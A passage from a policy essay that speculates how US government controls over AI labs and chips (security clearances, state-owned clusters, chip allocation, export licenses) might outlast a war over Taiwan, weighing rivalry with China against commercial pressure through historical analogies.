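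A researcher who received a security clearance and learned classified methods during a war would have to keep them secret for life, and the lab could not publish work that depended on them. Labs with cleared staff and guarded offices would have an advantage in bidding for later contracts and little reason to give it up. Employees without clearances, many of them foreign, would push to relax the rules, as would managers who wanted their whole staff to be able to work together. Each large lab would probably end up with a separate division for cleared staff.

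State-owned clusters resemble the rubber plants, except that a rubber plant kept its value for a decade and AI chips do not. If the government owned 100,000 chips and lost 9 percent of them a year, it would have about 62,000 after five years, all of them outdated. Congress would have to keep paying for replacements to maintain this form of control, whereas a license would stay in force if Congress did nothing. The national laboratories would lobby hard for the money and would probably get some of it. A government with its own machines would also need to issue fewer orders to private companies.

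### Rivalry with China and commercial pressure

One reason control might last is that a war over Taiwan would probably leave two armed rivals with advanced AI, much as 1945 left Washington facing Moscow. A Chinese surrender is very unlikely, and an armistice, a negotiated withdrawal or a Chinese success would all have this result. Officials could say that China might enter the next war with whatever model it trained during the ceasefire. By then they would have the staff, the data on chips and a few years of practice, which is the kind of learning Higgs describes. Companies that had grown used to military income would support them.

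One argument is that commercial pressure would end government control. Railroad owners and radio companies got their property back within sixteen months of the 1918 armistice, and AI labs and cloud companies have far more capital at stake. Many Americans hold their shares in retirement accounts, so millions of people who had never used the labs' products would oppose allocation. Labs could also point to customers lost abroad. An Indian bank or a German carmaker that could not rely on an American model would look for another, and some of the best free ones are Chinese.

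Foreign rivalry can also be a reason to end government control. In 1954, supporters of opening nuclear power to private companies argued that the United States would fall behind Britain and the Soviet Union if the government kept reactors to itself. A president who thought American AI labs led because of private competition could likewise argue that the country needed to release them to stay ahead of China.

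The two arguments apply to different controls. Commercial pressure is strongest against allocation, which takes chips from paying customers. It is weak against clearances and export licenses, which burden foreigners, start-ups and people who have not yet been hired. If chips became plentiful again within a year or two of a ceasefire, allocation would probably end soon after, but a license covering the most dangerous models could easily remain ten years later. If chips stayed scarce, allocation might last long enough for a generation of officials and companies to plan around it, and it would then be much harder to distinguish from ordinary policy.
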